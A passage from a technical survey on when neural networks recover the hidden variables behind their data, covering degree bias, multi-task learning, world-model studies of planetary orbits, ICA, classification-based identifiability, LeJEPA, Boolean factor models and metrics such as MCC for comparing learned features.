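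Recovery doesn't always need an exact match. Suppose the tasks are the hidden bits and the learner minimises average sensitivity. As a function of the features, each hidden bit is +1 on half of the settings, so it has no constant term. The average size of its parities is therefore at least 1, and equals 1 only if all the weight is on single features. In that case, the earlier lemma implies that the hidden bit is one of the features or its negation. For single-bit tasks, minimising average sensitivity therefore recovers the features as well as minimising degree does. We have no such argument for more complicated tasks.

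### Evidence from larger and newer models

Haris and colleagues tested the noise stability of trained language models by comparing a model's output on an input with its output on a noisy copy. If the input and its copy have correlation ρ, the noise multiplies the contribution of each degree-k term by ρ^k, so high-degree terms shrink most. If the output keeps a fraction 1 - δ of its full stability, terms of degree T or more account for at most δ/(1 - ρ^T) of the weight. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, for example, terms of degree 15 or more account for at most 1.3%.

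For inputs of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), terms of degree 15 or more carry an estimated 2% or so of the weight at most in BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, and at most 0.05% in GPT-2. A random function would have almost all its weight near degree 128, so these models are very far from random. But the theorem requires the learner to distinguish degree 1 from degree 2, and a bound at degree 15 can't show whether it does. The degree here also counts interactions between input tokens, not between hidden facts about the text.

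Haris and colleagues then rewarded networks for noise stability during training. This cut the time the networks needed to generalise by about 35% on algorithmic tasks, which included parities of a few bits, and by about 75% on next-word prediction. So training can deliberately strengthen the preference, at least for whole functions.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also supports a preference for simple functions and suggests why it arises. It starts from the finding that a transformer can compute parity with weights set by hand, but training rarely finds such weights. The loss oscillates sharply around them. The paper argues that higher-degree functions are harder for training to reach because they require larger weights and a more sharply curved loss.

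The preference can also do harm. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained networks on Boolean functions with noisy input bits. LSTMs generally failed, and transformers learned only some of the functions. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to their bias toward low sensitivity, and argues that a model with the opposite bias could in principle learn functions that they can't. Noise obscures high-degree terms more than low-degree ones. If each bit flips with probability 10%, a single bit has correlation 0.8 with its noisy copy, but for a parity of five bits the correlation is only 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

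Networks can still learn high-degree functions. As *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) recounts, Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary training learns parities of a few bits hidden among many. The network improves gradually without a visible change in its error, which then falls suddenly. But Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that gradient descent fails on large fixed parities in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The preference for low degree therefore affects both how long training takes and what the network finally learns, and a network trained for long enough may contain products that a briefly trained one would not.

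Transformers can also compute parity by a shortcut. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* describes earlier work in which a transformer memorised which numbers are odd. Such a network only needs to count the bits that are -1, which is a function of degree 1, and then look up whether the count is odd. The parity of ten bits has Fourier degree 10, but it may be much easier than that degree implies for a network that can look up the value of a sum.

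### Replacing half of the ReLU units

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea of compatibility by replacing a quarter of the ReLU units in each layer of their networks with units that return their input unchanged, and another quarter with units that square their input. They expected a network biased toward simple solutions to use whichever units suited the task.

In the first experiment, four-layer networks learned polynomials of one variable from inputs between -1 and 1, then predicted their values for inputs between -2 and 2. The test used 50 random polynomials of each degree from 1 to 3. Standard ReLU networks fitted the training range but predicted poorly outside it for degrees 2 and 3, because a ReLU network continues in straight lines far from its data. The mixed networks had much lower errors. They did slightly better even for degree 1, which ReLU networks already extend well.

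The second experiment used a small transformer that took three frames of a moving ball, or of two colliding balls, as input and predicted the next 29. It trained on a million sequences and was tested on balls larger and faster than any in training. Both versions had almost no training error, but the mixed version predicted the test sequences better on average over five runs. The result for the single ball is not very surprising, because a falling ball's height is a quadratic function of time and the new units can square their inputs. The collisions are a better test, because the speeds after impact depend on ratios of the masses, which no polynomial reproduces exactly.

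These two experiments show that units suited to the task improve extrapolation. The researchers measured only prediction error, so the results don't show that the networks recovered any hidden variables. The appendix's additional results for both experiments contain the straight-line tests, more example curves and a picture of one predicted collision, but no comparison between learned features and true variables.

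### Does training on many tasks yield the hidden variables?

The neuroscientists Johnston and Fusi (2023) tested this more directly in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. They scrambled five continuous hidden variables into an input of about 200 effective dimensions, then trained networks on several yes/no tasks at once. In each task, a random flat boundary divided the space of hidden variables into a "yes" side and a "no" side.

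The test for recovery fitted a linear readout on one half of the space and applied it to the other half. With eight tasks, a readout for a new yes/no question was right more than 90% of the time on the unseen half. With nine tasks, a readout for the value of a hidden variable explained more than 80% of its variation there. No task had required the network to report these values.

Another of Johnston and Fusi's experiments comes very close to the "no free lunch" result for representations. They cut each hidden variable into two equally likely halves, which divides the space into 2^5 = 32 chambers, and assigned each chamber to "yes" or "no" at random, so each task is a uniformly random ±1 function of five bits. Networks trained only on these tasks did not recover the hidden variables, as Theorem 4.4 suggests. Networks trained on a mix of random tasks and 15 flat-boundary tasks did. Recovery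 remained strong even with more than 45 random tasks, so a minority of simple tasks was enough.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a related result that needs no preference for simplicity. Their learner receives noisy observations and must give the correct probability of "yes" for each task. Let μ be the best estimate of the hidden variables after t observations with noise σ. If a task's boundary is c·x = b, the probability of "yes" is

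Φ(√t (c·μ - b)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting Φ gives c·μ - b, which measures how far μ lies from the boundary. With D hidden variables, D boundaries in independent directions give D linear equations, and these determine μ. The noise is essential. Without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and would reveal only the side of the boundary.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. With two hidden variables, a linear readout explained 96% of the variation in a quarter of the space it had not been fitted on, and 97% when it was fitted on all four quarters. A version of GPT-2 succeeded almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as hidden variables. But single units in both kinds of network responded to both variables. The networks had therefore recovered a linear mixture of the hidden variables, as in Johnston and Fusi's experiments, rather than one feature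 per variable. We should expect this when features can take any real value and the tasks' boundaries point in random directions.

The number of tasks matters less than the number of independent quantities they require the model to predict. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained a model whose environment had four hidden coordinates, and varied the number of independent combinations it had to predict from one to four. The model stored as many coordinates as there were combinations to predict. In a separate environment, a model trained to predict the next item did not store a hidden coefficient that it could have worked out from its data. Tracking the coefficient would have improved the training loss by only about 0.3%. The model learned the coefficient when Vakalis added a task that required it. Theorem 4.8 assumes that the learner solves every task exactly,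 so it can't be used to predict when a network will fail to learn a hidden variable because doing so would barely improve the loss.

A learner can also perform well while recovering the hidden features poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, 2026) studied agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, on tasks as simple as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents that saw only images earned high rewards even though their internal predictions soon diverged from what happened. When the researchers removed the parts of one agent that estimated rewards and chose actions, so it had to rely on those predictions alone, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks. In a version of this agent trained on 30 tasks, reward was uncorrelated with the accuracy of the internal predictions.

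### Planetary orbits: Kepler or Newton?

The best-known negative result comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then asked whether it had learned the variables of Newton's mechanics: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

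They trained the network further on small new tasks that were simple functions of the Newtonian variables and examined how it extrapolated, rather than looking for these variables inside it. By Wolpert's theorem, no learner is best for all functions, so each one favours some. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of the Newtonian variables. This network did not, and it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

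They also trained it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass. A comparison model that was given the true variables recovered Newton's law every time.

Their results on the board game Othello suggest that a network can learn which moves are legal without learning the exact board. Networks trained on 20 million games chose legal moves about 90% of the time. When one network was used to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still produced one with the correct set of legal moves. Two boards with the same legal moves are equivalent for choosing a legal next move, so distinguishing them would do little to improve the network's predictions. This doesn't contradict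 Theorem 4.8, which requires that the tasks depend on all the hidden variables and that enough of the tasks are simple. But it shows that accurate prediction on one kind of task is weak evidence that a network has learned the variables we have in mind.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network's design was responsible. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random initial code, so neighbouring positions had unrelated codes at the start of training. Even after training, a linear readout of the codes explained only 86% of the variation in position. Without a reliable representation of position, a network can hardly compute distances or a force that depends on them.

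Liu and colleagues therefore gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not accumulate. The network produced accurate orbits but still did not recover Newton's variables. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

| Past positions visible | Force (variation explained by a linear readout) | Shape of the ellipse |
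|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | About 99.8% |

With 100 positions, the network represented the orbit as Kepler did, by the size and orientation of an ellipse. With only two, it represented the force. A standard approximation shows why. If r_t is the planet's position at step t, Δt is the time between steps and a(r_t) is the acceleration due to gravity, then

r_(t+1) ≈ 2r_t - r_(t-1) + (Δt)² a(r_t).

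A network that is given the last two positions only has to compute the acceleration, because it already has everything else on the right-hand side. With 100 noisy positions, fitting a curve through all of them is the better method.

Both networks trained on the same orbits and the same task, and both sets of variables correctly describe the motion. The length of the network's memory determined which set it learned. The network with the longer memory predicted more accurately, so choosing the network with the lower error would have meant choosing the ellipses.

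The reply doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. It uses a simpler simulation with a single time step, and although a linear readout shows that the force is available in the network, it doesn't show that the network would use it in a new task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method also requires knowing which variables to look for. They shortened the network's memory to two positions because they already knew that two are enough to apply Newton's laws.

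## Choosing another assumption when the degree argument fails

The degree argument needs tasks of low degree in the hidden bits and a network for which low-degree functions are simple. When neither is plausible, other proofs of uniqueness rely on assumptions about how the hidden variables are distributed, how labels depend on them, or how they change between two views of a scene. Most of these proofs allow features to take any real value, so linear mixing becomes the main obstacle.

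### Independent sources, mixed linearly

Linear ICA assumes that the observations x are weighted sums of independent hidden variables z, called sources, so x = Az for an unknown invertible matrix A. For example, each of several microphones in a room records a different weighted sum of the same voices.

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists the changes that we cannot detect from any data. We can reorder the sources, shift them by a constant, or multiply one by any non-zero number and divide its column of the mixing matrix A by the same number. If at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine everything else. The theorem in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) is that, under this condition, the entries of Cz are independent only if the matrix C just reorders and rescales the sources z.

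The proof uses a result of Darmois and Skitovich, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes as the same theorem in other words. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. Two recovered sources therefore can't share a non-Gaussian source. They also can't share just one Gaussian source, because they would then be correlated. So each true source appears in only one recovered source, and because C is invertible, each recovered source contains exactly one true source.

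For example, if the sources z1 and z2 are fair bits, the rotated pair (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 - z2)/√2 is uncorrelated but dependent, because whenever one of the two is non-zero, the other is 0. ICA therefore rejects the pair. Many algorithms find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian directions. One measure of how far a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is from Gaussian is its excess kurtosis, E[y⁴] - 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian and -2 for a fair bit. For the mixture cos θ z1 + sin θ z2, it equals -2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is -2 when the mixture is a single bit and only -1 at 45 degrees.

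As shown earlier, the same rotation turns two independent standard Gaussians into another independent pair, so ICA cannot use independence to tell the two pairs apart. *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis* (2014) shows that with Gaussian sources, the distribution of the data depends on the mixing matrix A only through AAᵀ, and rotating the sources before mixing leaves AAᵀ unchanged.

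Gaussian sources can still be identifiable if something else distinguishes them. *σ-PCA* (2023) notes that if A is a rotation and the sources have different variances, the directions of greatest variance recover them up to sign. Sources can also be identifiable if their distributions change over time or if they are correlated over time.

A camera doesn't produce weighted sums of the facts in a scene, so linear ICA is rarely enough by itself. It is more useful as a second step, after another method has recovered the hidden variables up to linear mixing. ICA can then remove the mixing if the variables are independent and non-Gaussian.

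### Class probabilities as linear equations

Ordinary classification can provide the first step. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each class c has a central direction v_c in the space of hidden variables. Each image has a hidden vector z of length 1. Within a class, these vectors cluster around v_c with density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩), and a larger κ makes the cluster tighter. The renderer can be any invertible function.

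If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of class c against class c' are

log p(c | z) - log p(c' | z) = κ⟨v_c - v_c', z⟩.

A standard classifier computes features f(x) and scores each class with a weighted sum of them. Its log-odds are therefore β⟨w_c - w_c', f(x)⟩, where w_c holds the weights for class c and β is a scale. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the classifier's probabilities are correct, and its log-odds then equal the true log-odds for every pair of classes. With enough classes pointing in different directions, f(x) must then be a linear function of the hidden features z. Vafidis and colleagues used the same idea for yes/no tasks with noisy observations.

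The labels don't have to be meaningful. The theorem also covers DIET, a method that gives every training image its own label and trains the network to recognise altered copies of that image.

The key assumption is that the log-odds have degree 1 in the hidden variables. If the log-odds were instead weighted sums of z1, z1z2 and z3, the same proof would recover those three quantities up to linear mixing. Linear log-odds therefore serve the same purpose here as degree-1 tasks do in Theorem 4.8.

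In simulations with 100 classes, a linear readout of the features explained 99.8% of the variation in five hidden variables, 97.2% in ten and 82.1% in twenty. With five variables and much tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10), it explained only 65.5%, although every assumption still held. The theorem applies to a perfectly trained network, and these networks probably fell short of that. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in rendered images. On one dataset, the best linear prediction of an object's size had a correlation of 0.21 with the true size when it used raw pixels, and 0.99 when it used the features of a ResNet-18.

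### Too few dimensions

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) drops the assumption about clusters and requires only that the log-odds are linear in the n hidden variables. The result depends on n', the number of independent weighted sums of these variables that affect the labels. If the network has at least n' features, each feature is a weighted sum of the hidden variables plus an arbitrary part that the classifier ignores. If n' is less than n, the labels provide no information about some directions, and the theorem recovers only the n' weighted sums.

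If the network has fewer than n' features, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. A linear encoder would have to ignore some direction that affects the labels, so moving z in that direction would change the true probabilities but not the network's output. A nonlinear encoder can adjust its features to reduce the resulting error.

Zhou and Klindt tested this with n' = 8 and networks of 2 to 10 features. With fewer than eight features, nonlinear encoders predicted the class probabilities better than linear ones for all three distributions of hidden variables they tried. With eight or more features, both kinds of encoder were almost perfect.

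### From linear mixing to separate variables

Zhou and Klindt then give two sets of conditions that remove the mixing. In the first, the hidden variables are never negative, and within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions. There are as many features as hidden variables, and the features can't be negative either. Among all such solutions with a fixed amount of variation within classes, the learner picks the one with the lowest average sum of squared features, called the energy.

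An example shows why low energy separates the variables. In a class where z1 and z2 both have mean 1, suppose each has an average square of 2 and the average of z1z2 is 1. The features (z1, z2) then have energy 4. The features (0.8z1 + 0.6z2, 0.6z1 + 0.8z2) have the same variation within the class, but their energy is 5.92 because each square contains the extra term 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × z1z2. Negative weights could cancel this term, but they would sometimes make a feature negative. In the lowest-energy solution, each feature therefore depends on exactly one hidden variable, and only the order and positive scale of the features are undetermined.

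The experiments used five hidden variables and measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average absolute correlation between the true variables and their best-matching features. Training was slow to separate the variables. Only three of ten runs reached an MCC of 0.9 within a million updates without an energy cost, while all ten did with the strongest weight decay tested. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which also discourages large features.

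Zhou and Klindt also broke the assumptions one at a time, keeping the weight decay in most tests.

| Change | MCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Features may be negative | 0.968 |
| Hidden variables correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.968 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential hidden variables | 0.668 |
| Each hidden variable's sign flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Each hidden variable's sign flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |

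Allowing negative features made little difference, but recovery failed when the hidden variables could be negative. The assumption that matters therefore can't be checked directly, because only the features can be observed. The theorem also requires the hidden variables to have equal entropy, a measure of spread, in every class. A strong violation reduced the MCC to 0.66, while a linear readout still scored 0.96. Giving each class its own constant in the classifier reversed most of the drop.

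The second set of conditions applies when the labels depend on fewer weighted sums than there are hidden variables. Suppose the labels depend on three hidden variables only through a = z1 + z3 and b = z2 + z3. If at most one variable is non-zero at a time, a and b determine all three. For example, (a, b) = (5, 0) means z1 = 5, (0, 5) means z2 = 5, and (5, 5) means z3 = 5. If two can be non-zero, (5, 5) could also mean z1 = z2 = 5.

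The general condition uses the spark of a matrix, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If at most k hidden variables are non-zero at once, two different hidden vectors differ in at most 2k places. If the spark is above 2k, any two such vectors give different weighted sums. In the example the spark is 3, which is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

This guarantees a unique answer for someone who knows the mixing matrix, but a researcher with only the features must learn the matrix too. Zhou and Klindt tested both cases with 16 hidden variables and eight weighted sums. With the matrix known, a method that looks for sparse solutions recovered the variables almost perfectly. When the matrix had to be learned, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active variable and clearly lower with two or three. They present the theorem as an explanation of why sparse autoencoders work,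 but sparse autoencoders have to learn the matrix, which is the harder problem. They also gave the hidden variables directly to a linear encoder, so they did not test whether a network could first undo a nonlinear renderer.

### A second view of the same scene

Hidden variables can also be identifiable without labels if we observe each scene twice. The LeJEPA training method gives a network two views of the same content, such as nearby video frames. It makes the features of the two views as similar as possible while keeping the distribution of all features close to a standard Gaussian, which prevents them all from collapsing to one value.

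In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) assume that the N hidden variables are independent standard Gaussians. If the first view has hidden variables z, the second has z' = ρz + √(1 - ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between views. When the N learned features each have variance 1, the average squared distance between the two views' features is 2N minus twice the sum of each feature's correlation across views. Minimizing this distance therefore favors the features that change least between views.

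The proof expands each feature in Hermite polynomials, which form a basis for functions of Gaussian variables, as parities do for functions of fair bits. Suppose each bit also has correlation ρ with its value in the second view.

| | Fair bits | Gaussian variables |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks of degree 1 | z1, z2, ... | z1, z2, ... |
| Building blocks of degree 2 | z1z2, ... | z1z2, (z1² - 1)/√2, ... |
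| Correlation across views at degree k | ρ^k | ρ^k |
| Features that reach the maximum, ρ | Single bits and their negations, if features must be ±1 | Any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1 |

If a feature has mean 0 and a share w_k of its variance at degree k, its correlation across views is w_1ρ + w_2ρ² + w_3ρ³ and so on. With ρ = 0.9, a degree-1 feature has a correlation of 0.9 and a degree-2 feature only 0.81. The correlation is highest only when all the variance is at degree 1, so the best features are linear. Here the training loss itself penalises every higher degree, whereas Theorem 4.8 needs a network that is biased toward low degree.

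A rotation remains because it changes neither the Gaussian distribution nor the correlation across views, so both parts of the loss stay the same. ICA can't remove the rotation afterwards because the sources are Gaussian.

Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse. They consider all worlds in which the hidden variables are independent, both views have the same distribution, and the second view adds noise that doesn't depend on the first. Among these worlds, only Gaussian hidden variables guarantee linear recovery. In the limit of small changes between views, the most predictable function φ of one hidden variable with density p satisfies

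φ'' + (log p)' φ' = -λφ

for some positive constant λ. If φ is linear, say φ(z) = z - μ, then φ'' = 0 and φ' = 1, so (log p)' = -λ(z - μ). The logarithm of the density is then a downward parabola, which makes the density a bell curve. For any other distribution, the most predictable function still rises with z, but along a curve.

The table implies a result for bits, which Klindt and colleagues do not treat. Suppose the true features are uncorrelated and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features that change least all have degree 1, so by the earlier lemma they are the true bits up to order and sign, and the learner needs no tasks. This doesn't conflict with the uniqueness of Gaussians, because noise that is independent of a bit's value can't produce flips between +1 and −1.

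Both versions assume that all hidden variables change equally fast. If "outdoors" and "night" each have correlation 0.9 across views and "animal" has only 0.5, the product of the first two has correlation 0.81, so the learner would keep the product and drop "animal".

Something similar may have happened with a simulated robot arm that Klindt and colleagues filmed. When they sampled the two joint angles from Gaussians, a linear readout recovered 95% of the variation. On recordings of the arm reaching for targets, the angles were not Gaussian and one joint moved faster than the other. Between frames two steps apart, the slower joint's angle had correlation 0.999 and the faster joint's had 0.996. For Gaussian variables, a degree-2 function of the slower joint's angle would have correlation 0.998, higher than the faster joint's. The readout recovered almost nothing of the faster joint. With frames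 16 steps apart, this advantage disappeared and the readout recovered 87%.

When the assumptions hold only approximately, a third theorem bounds the error. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum and ε the distance of the features' covariance matrix from the identity. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 - ρ)), the squared error after the best rotation, summed over all features, is at most D + (ε + D)². For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, this bound is 0.11.

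In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout explained more than 99.9% of the variation for up to 2,048 hidden variables. In tests with eight hidden variables, a network with fewer than eight features kept some directions intact and dropped the rest. With more than eight, recovery stopped improving, and the features no longer varied equally in all directions. This change revealed the number of hidden variables without access to them, which would be useful for any method that needs this number.

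### Hidden causes of yes/no observations

The last option is to return to hidden bits and assume that we observe their effects directly. In an exam, for example, each hidden bit represents whether a student has a particular skill, and we observe which questions the student answers correctly. A table Q lists the skills each question requires, and a student answers a question correctly only if they have all of them. The aim is to recover Q from the frequency of each answer pattern across many students.

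A pure node is an observation that depends on exactly one hidden bit, such as a question that requires a single skill. It corresponds to a degree-1 yes/no task, because in both cases the answer is the hidden bit. Earlier proofs generally required a pure node for every hidden bit. Without pure nodes, recovery can fail. Suppose three questions require skills 1 and 2, skills 1 and 3, and skills 2 and 3. A student with at most one skill gets everything wrong, a student with two gets one question right, and a student with all three gets everything right. The same answers would result if each question required a single skill of its own and no student had exactly two of those skills. The first of those "skills" would really be the combination of skills 1 and 2.

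In *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models*, Lin and Xu prove that pure nodes aren't necessary for identifiability. Their theorem assumes that every answer pattern the table Q allows has positive probability. Q is then identifiable, up to the order of the skills, if and only if no other table with the same number of skills allows all of these patterns. The other table may allow additional patterns, because it can give them probability 0.

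For example, six questions that each require a different pair of four skills identify Q, even though no question is a pure node. But identifying Q does not always identify each student's skills. A student with one skill and a student with none both get every question wrong, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

Checking every rival table would take too long, so Lin and Xu first apply two quick tests. For any two skills, some question must require the first but not the second, and another the reverse. For any three skills, some question must require exactly one of them. The three-question exam fails the second test. For tables that these tests don't settle, Lin and Xu use a satisfiability solver to look for a rival whose skills are bundles of the original ones. The solver is a program that searches for true/false values meeting a list of logical conditions. Q is identifiable if the solver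 proves that no such rival exists, and not identifiable if it finds one. All 1,000 random tables with 50 questions and ten skills were identifiable, although none had a pure node for every skill and 62% had no pure nodes.

The results extend to students who guess or slip. If a single unknown error rate applies to both guesses and slips on every question, Q must meet the same condition and there must be more questions than skills. If the rates differ between questions, it is enough for one group of questions to meet the condition and the rest to pass the two-skill test.

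Gordon, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability of Product of Experts Models*, ask how many observations it takes to identify a noisier model. The model has ℓ independent hidden bits, and each bit multiplies the probability of a "yes" by one of two unknown factors, depending on the bit's value. All observations follow the same rule and are independent once the hidden bits are fixed. We count observations per case, such as questions per student, and assume unlimited cases.

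Because the observations are interchangeable, n of them provide only n numbers, the probabilities that the first k are all "yes" for k from 1 to n. The previous bound on how many observations are enough for ℓ hidden bits was 2^(ℓ+1) - 1, or 2,047 for ten bits. Gordon and colleagues reduce it to 4ℓ + 1, or 41, when the hidden bits can have any probabilities. For fair bits they state that ℓ observations are enough, but the count should be ℓ + 1. With one hidden bit, a single observation reveals only the average of the two factors, so we need a second to find both. Their proof works with this correction.

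The remaining symmetries include signed permutations of the hidden bits. We can also multiply both factors of one bit by a constant and divide both factors of another bit by the same constant. The proof shows only that, apart from this rescaling, there are generally finitely many solutions. It is still unknown whether these solutions are all signed permutations of one another, or how to find them efficiently.

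### What the data can confirm

Each route depends on assumptions that we can disprove with data but not confirm. In linear ICA, we can test whether the recovered sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and the model is wrong if they aren't. Even if they are, a nonlinear mixture of other independent sources could have produced the same data, so linearity remains an assumption.

In classification, a good fit is even weaker evidence for the main premise, that the log-odds are linear in the hidden variables. Any classifier with a standard final layer has log-odds that are linear in its own learned features, even if the true log-odds are not linear in the hidden variables. We can check whether its probabilities are accurate and count the dimensions it uses, but we have to assume linearity in the hidden variables. We also can't observe whether the hidden variables are non-negative or sparse,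 even though we can see whether the learned features are non-negative.

LeJEPA makes the features roughly Gaussian by design, so their distribution isn't evidence about the hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can learn from observations alone whether the hidden variables are Gaussian. We can at least test whether all features have the same correlation across views, as the theorem predicts.

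For the exam model, we can use the solver to determine whether a given table is identifiable, but not whether students need every listed skill or how many skills there are. In the product-of-experts model, we can test whether the observations are interchangeable and use any observations beyond the required number for further checks.

| Premise | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Tasks of low degree, ±1 features and a preference for low degree | Order and sign |
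| Linear mixing of independent sources, at most one Gaussian | Order, sign and scale, plus a constant shift |
| Log-odds linear in the hidden variables, enough features | Linear mixing |
| The same, with exponential hidden variables, non-negative features, equal numbers of both, and low energy | Order and positive scale |
| Log-odds linear in sparse hidden variables, spark above 2k | Nothing if the mixing matrix is known; otherwise the matrix must be learned |
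| Gaussian hidden variables, two views with equal correlations | Rotation or reflection |
| Observations that require all their listed hidden bits, no rival table | Order of the bits; some individuals' bits may also stay unknown |
| Product of experts with independent hidden bits | Order, sign and a rescaling of the factors, possibly with finitely many other solutions |

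## Measuring recovery and agreement between runs

We can't confirm every assumption behind a uniqueness proof from data, so we also have to measure what a model learned. When we know the true features, usually because we generated the data ourselves, we can compare the learned features with them directly. On real data, we can only compare one trained model with another.

### Matching learned features to true ones

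The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) from the previous section. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Correlate every true feature with every learned feature over a set of test inputs.
2. Take absolute values, so that a flipped sign doesn't count as an error.
3. Pair each true feature with a different learned feature, choosing the pairing with the highest total. (The Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every pairing.)
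4. Average the correlations of the pairs.

Suppose the model has learned (z1, z1z2, z1z3) and all eight settings of the three-bit scene are equally likely. Any two different parities then have correlation 0, so the only nonzero entry in the table of correlations between learned and true features is the one for z1 with itself.

| | Learned z1 | Learned z1z2 | Learned z1z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True z1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
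| True z2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True z3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best pairing has a total of 1, so the MCC is 1/3, although the features hold all the information in the hidden bits.

The same features can score much higher if the bits are lopsided. Suppose only a tenth of the scenes contain an animal, while "outdoors" and "night" remain fair and all three facts are independent. Then z1 is -1 in 90% of scenes, so z1z2 equals -z2 in those scenes and its absolute correlation with z2 is 0.8. The same is true of z1z3 and z3, so the MCC rises to (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.87. If we know the hidden bits, we can avoid this by testing on a set in which every combination of them appears equally often.

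### What a probe can and can't reveal

Many researchers fit a probe to all the learned features instead. If the bits are fair and we fit a linear probe for z2 to the features (z1, z1z2, z1z3) by least squares or logistic regression, every weight is 0 and the probe does no better than chance. But a linear rule chosen for accuracy alone can reach 75%. This rule predicts "outdoors" only when the first two features are both +1, and it is wrong only when both are -1. An accuracy of 75% is therefore weak evidence that a feature is linear.

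A linear probe can succeed even when every feature is a mixture. With the features 0.8z1 + 0.6z2 and 0.6z1 - 0.8z2, it recovers both bits perfectly, but the MCC is 0.8. In Zhou and Klindt's training experiments, a linear map recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly in all four settings, but only one setting, exponential variables with non-negative outputs, gave one variable per feature.

A nonlinear probe is even less informative, because a flexible enough one can undo any relabelling. It could also recover the bits from the image itself, so we should run the same probe on the raw input. If it does as well there, its success is not evidence of what the model learned.

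### Large dictionaries and unequal counts

A large dictionary can score well by luck. In the three-bit scene, only 35 features, ignoring sign, are +1 at exactly half of the settings. A dictionary that listed all 35 would contain the three true bits and get a perfect MCC without learning anything.

Small test sets add to the problem. With 100 test images, the best of ten unrelated features has an absolute correlation of about 0.2 with a given true feature, and the best of 16,384 has about 0.4. With 10,000 images, these figures fall to about 0.02 and 0.04. We can remove this chance effect by choosing the pairing on one set of images and calculating the correlations on another. We can also score a random dictionary of the same size to find out how much of a score comes from dictionary size.

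If the two feature counts differ, we have to choose which one to divide by. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) divides by the smaller count. A model whose only feature is z1 then scores 1, even though it missed two of the three hidden bits. To measure whether the model recovered all the true features, it is better to divide by the number of true features, which gives 1/3.

Neither rule penalizes extra learned features. A model with z1, z2, z3 and three of their products scores 1, but a person who picks one of its features at random to interpret has an even chance of picking a product. The number of learned features with no true counterpart is therefore worth reporting separately.

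### Comparing two runs

When we don't know the true features, we can put a second training run in their place and apply the same procedure. For sparse autoencoders, researchers usually compare the directions in the two dictionaries, a1, ..., an and b1, ..., bn, instead of correlating activations:

agreement = (1/n) × the largest total of |cos(a_i, b_j)| over all one-to-one pairings

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

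Low agreement between two runs limits how accurately both can have recovered the true features. If two paired directions have a cosine of 0.8, the angle between them is about 37 degrees. If both are estimates of the same true direction, at least one must be off by 18 degrees or more, so its cosine with the true direction is at most 0.95. High agreement does not guarantee that either estimate is close to the true direction.

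Agreement also matters in practice because, as Squires and Ravikumar point out, the "same" intervention on a concept changes the network differently if two runs yield different features.

### How much do sparse autoencoders agree?

In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder computes a weight for each dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the weighted entries. The weights together are called the code. A standard sparse autoencoder uses ReLU units and a penalty on the total size of the weights to keep most of them at 0. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest weights.

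The finding that only 30% of features recurred in Llama 3 8B comes from a strict test. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 entries each shared 42% of their features by this standard. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

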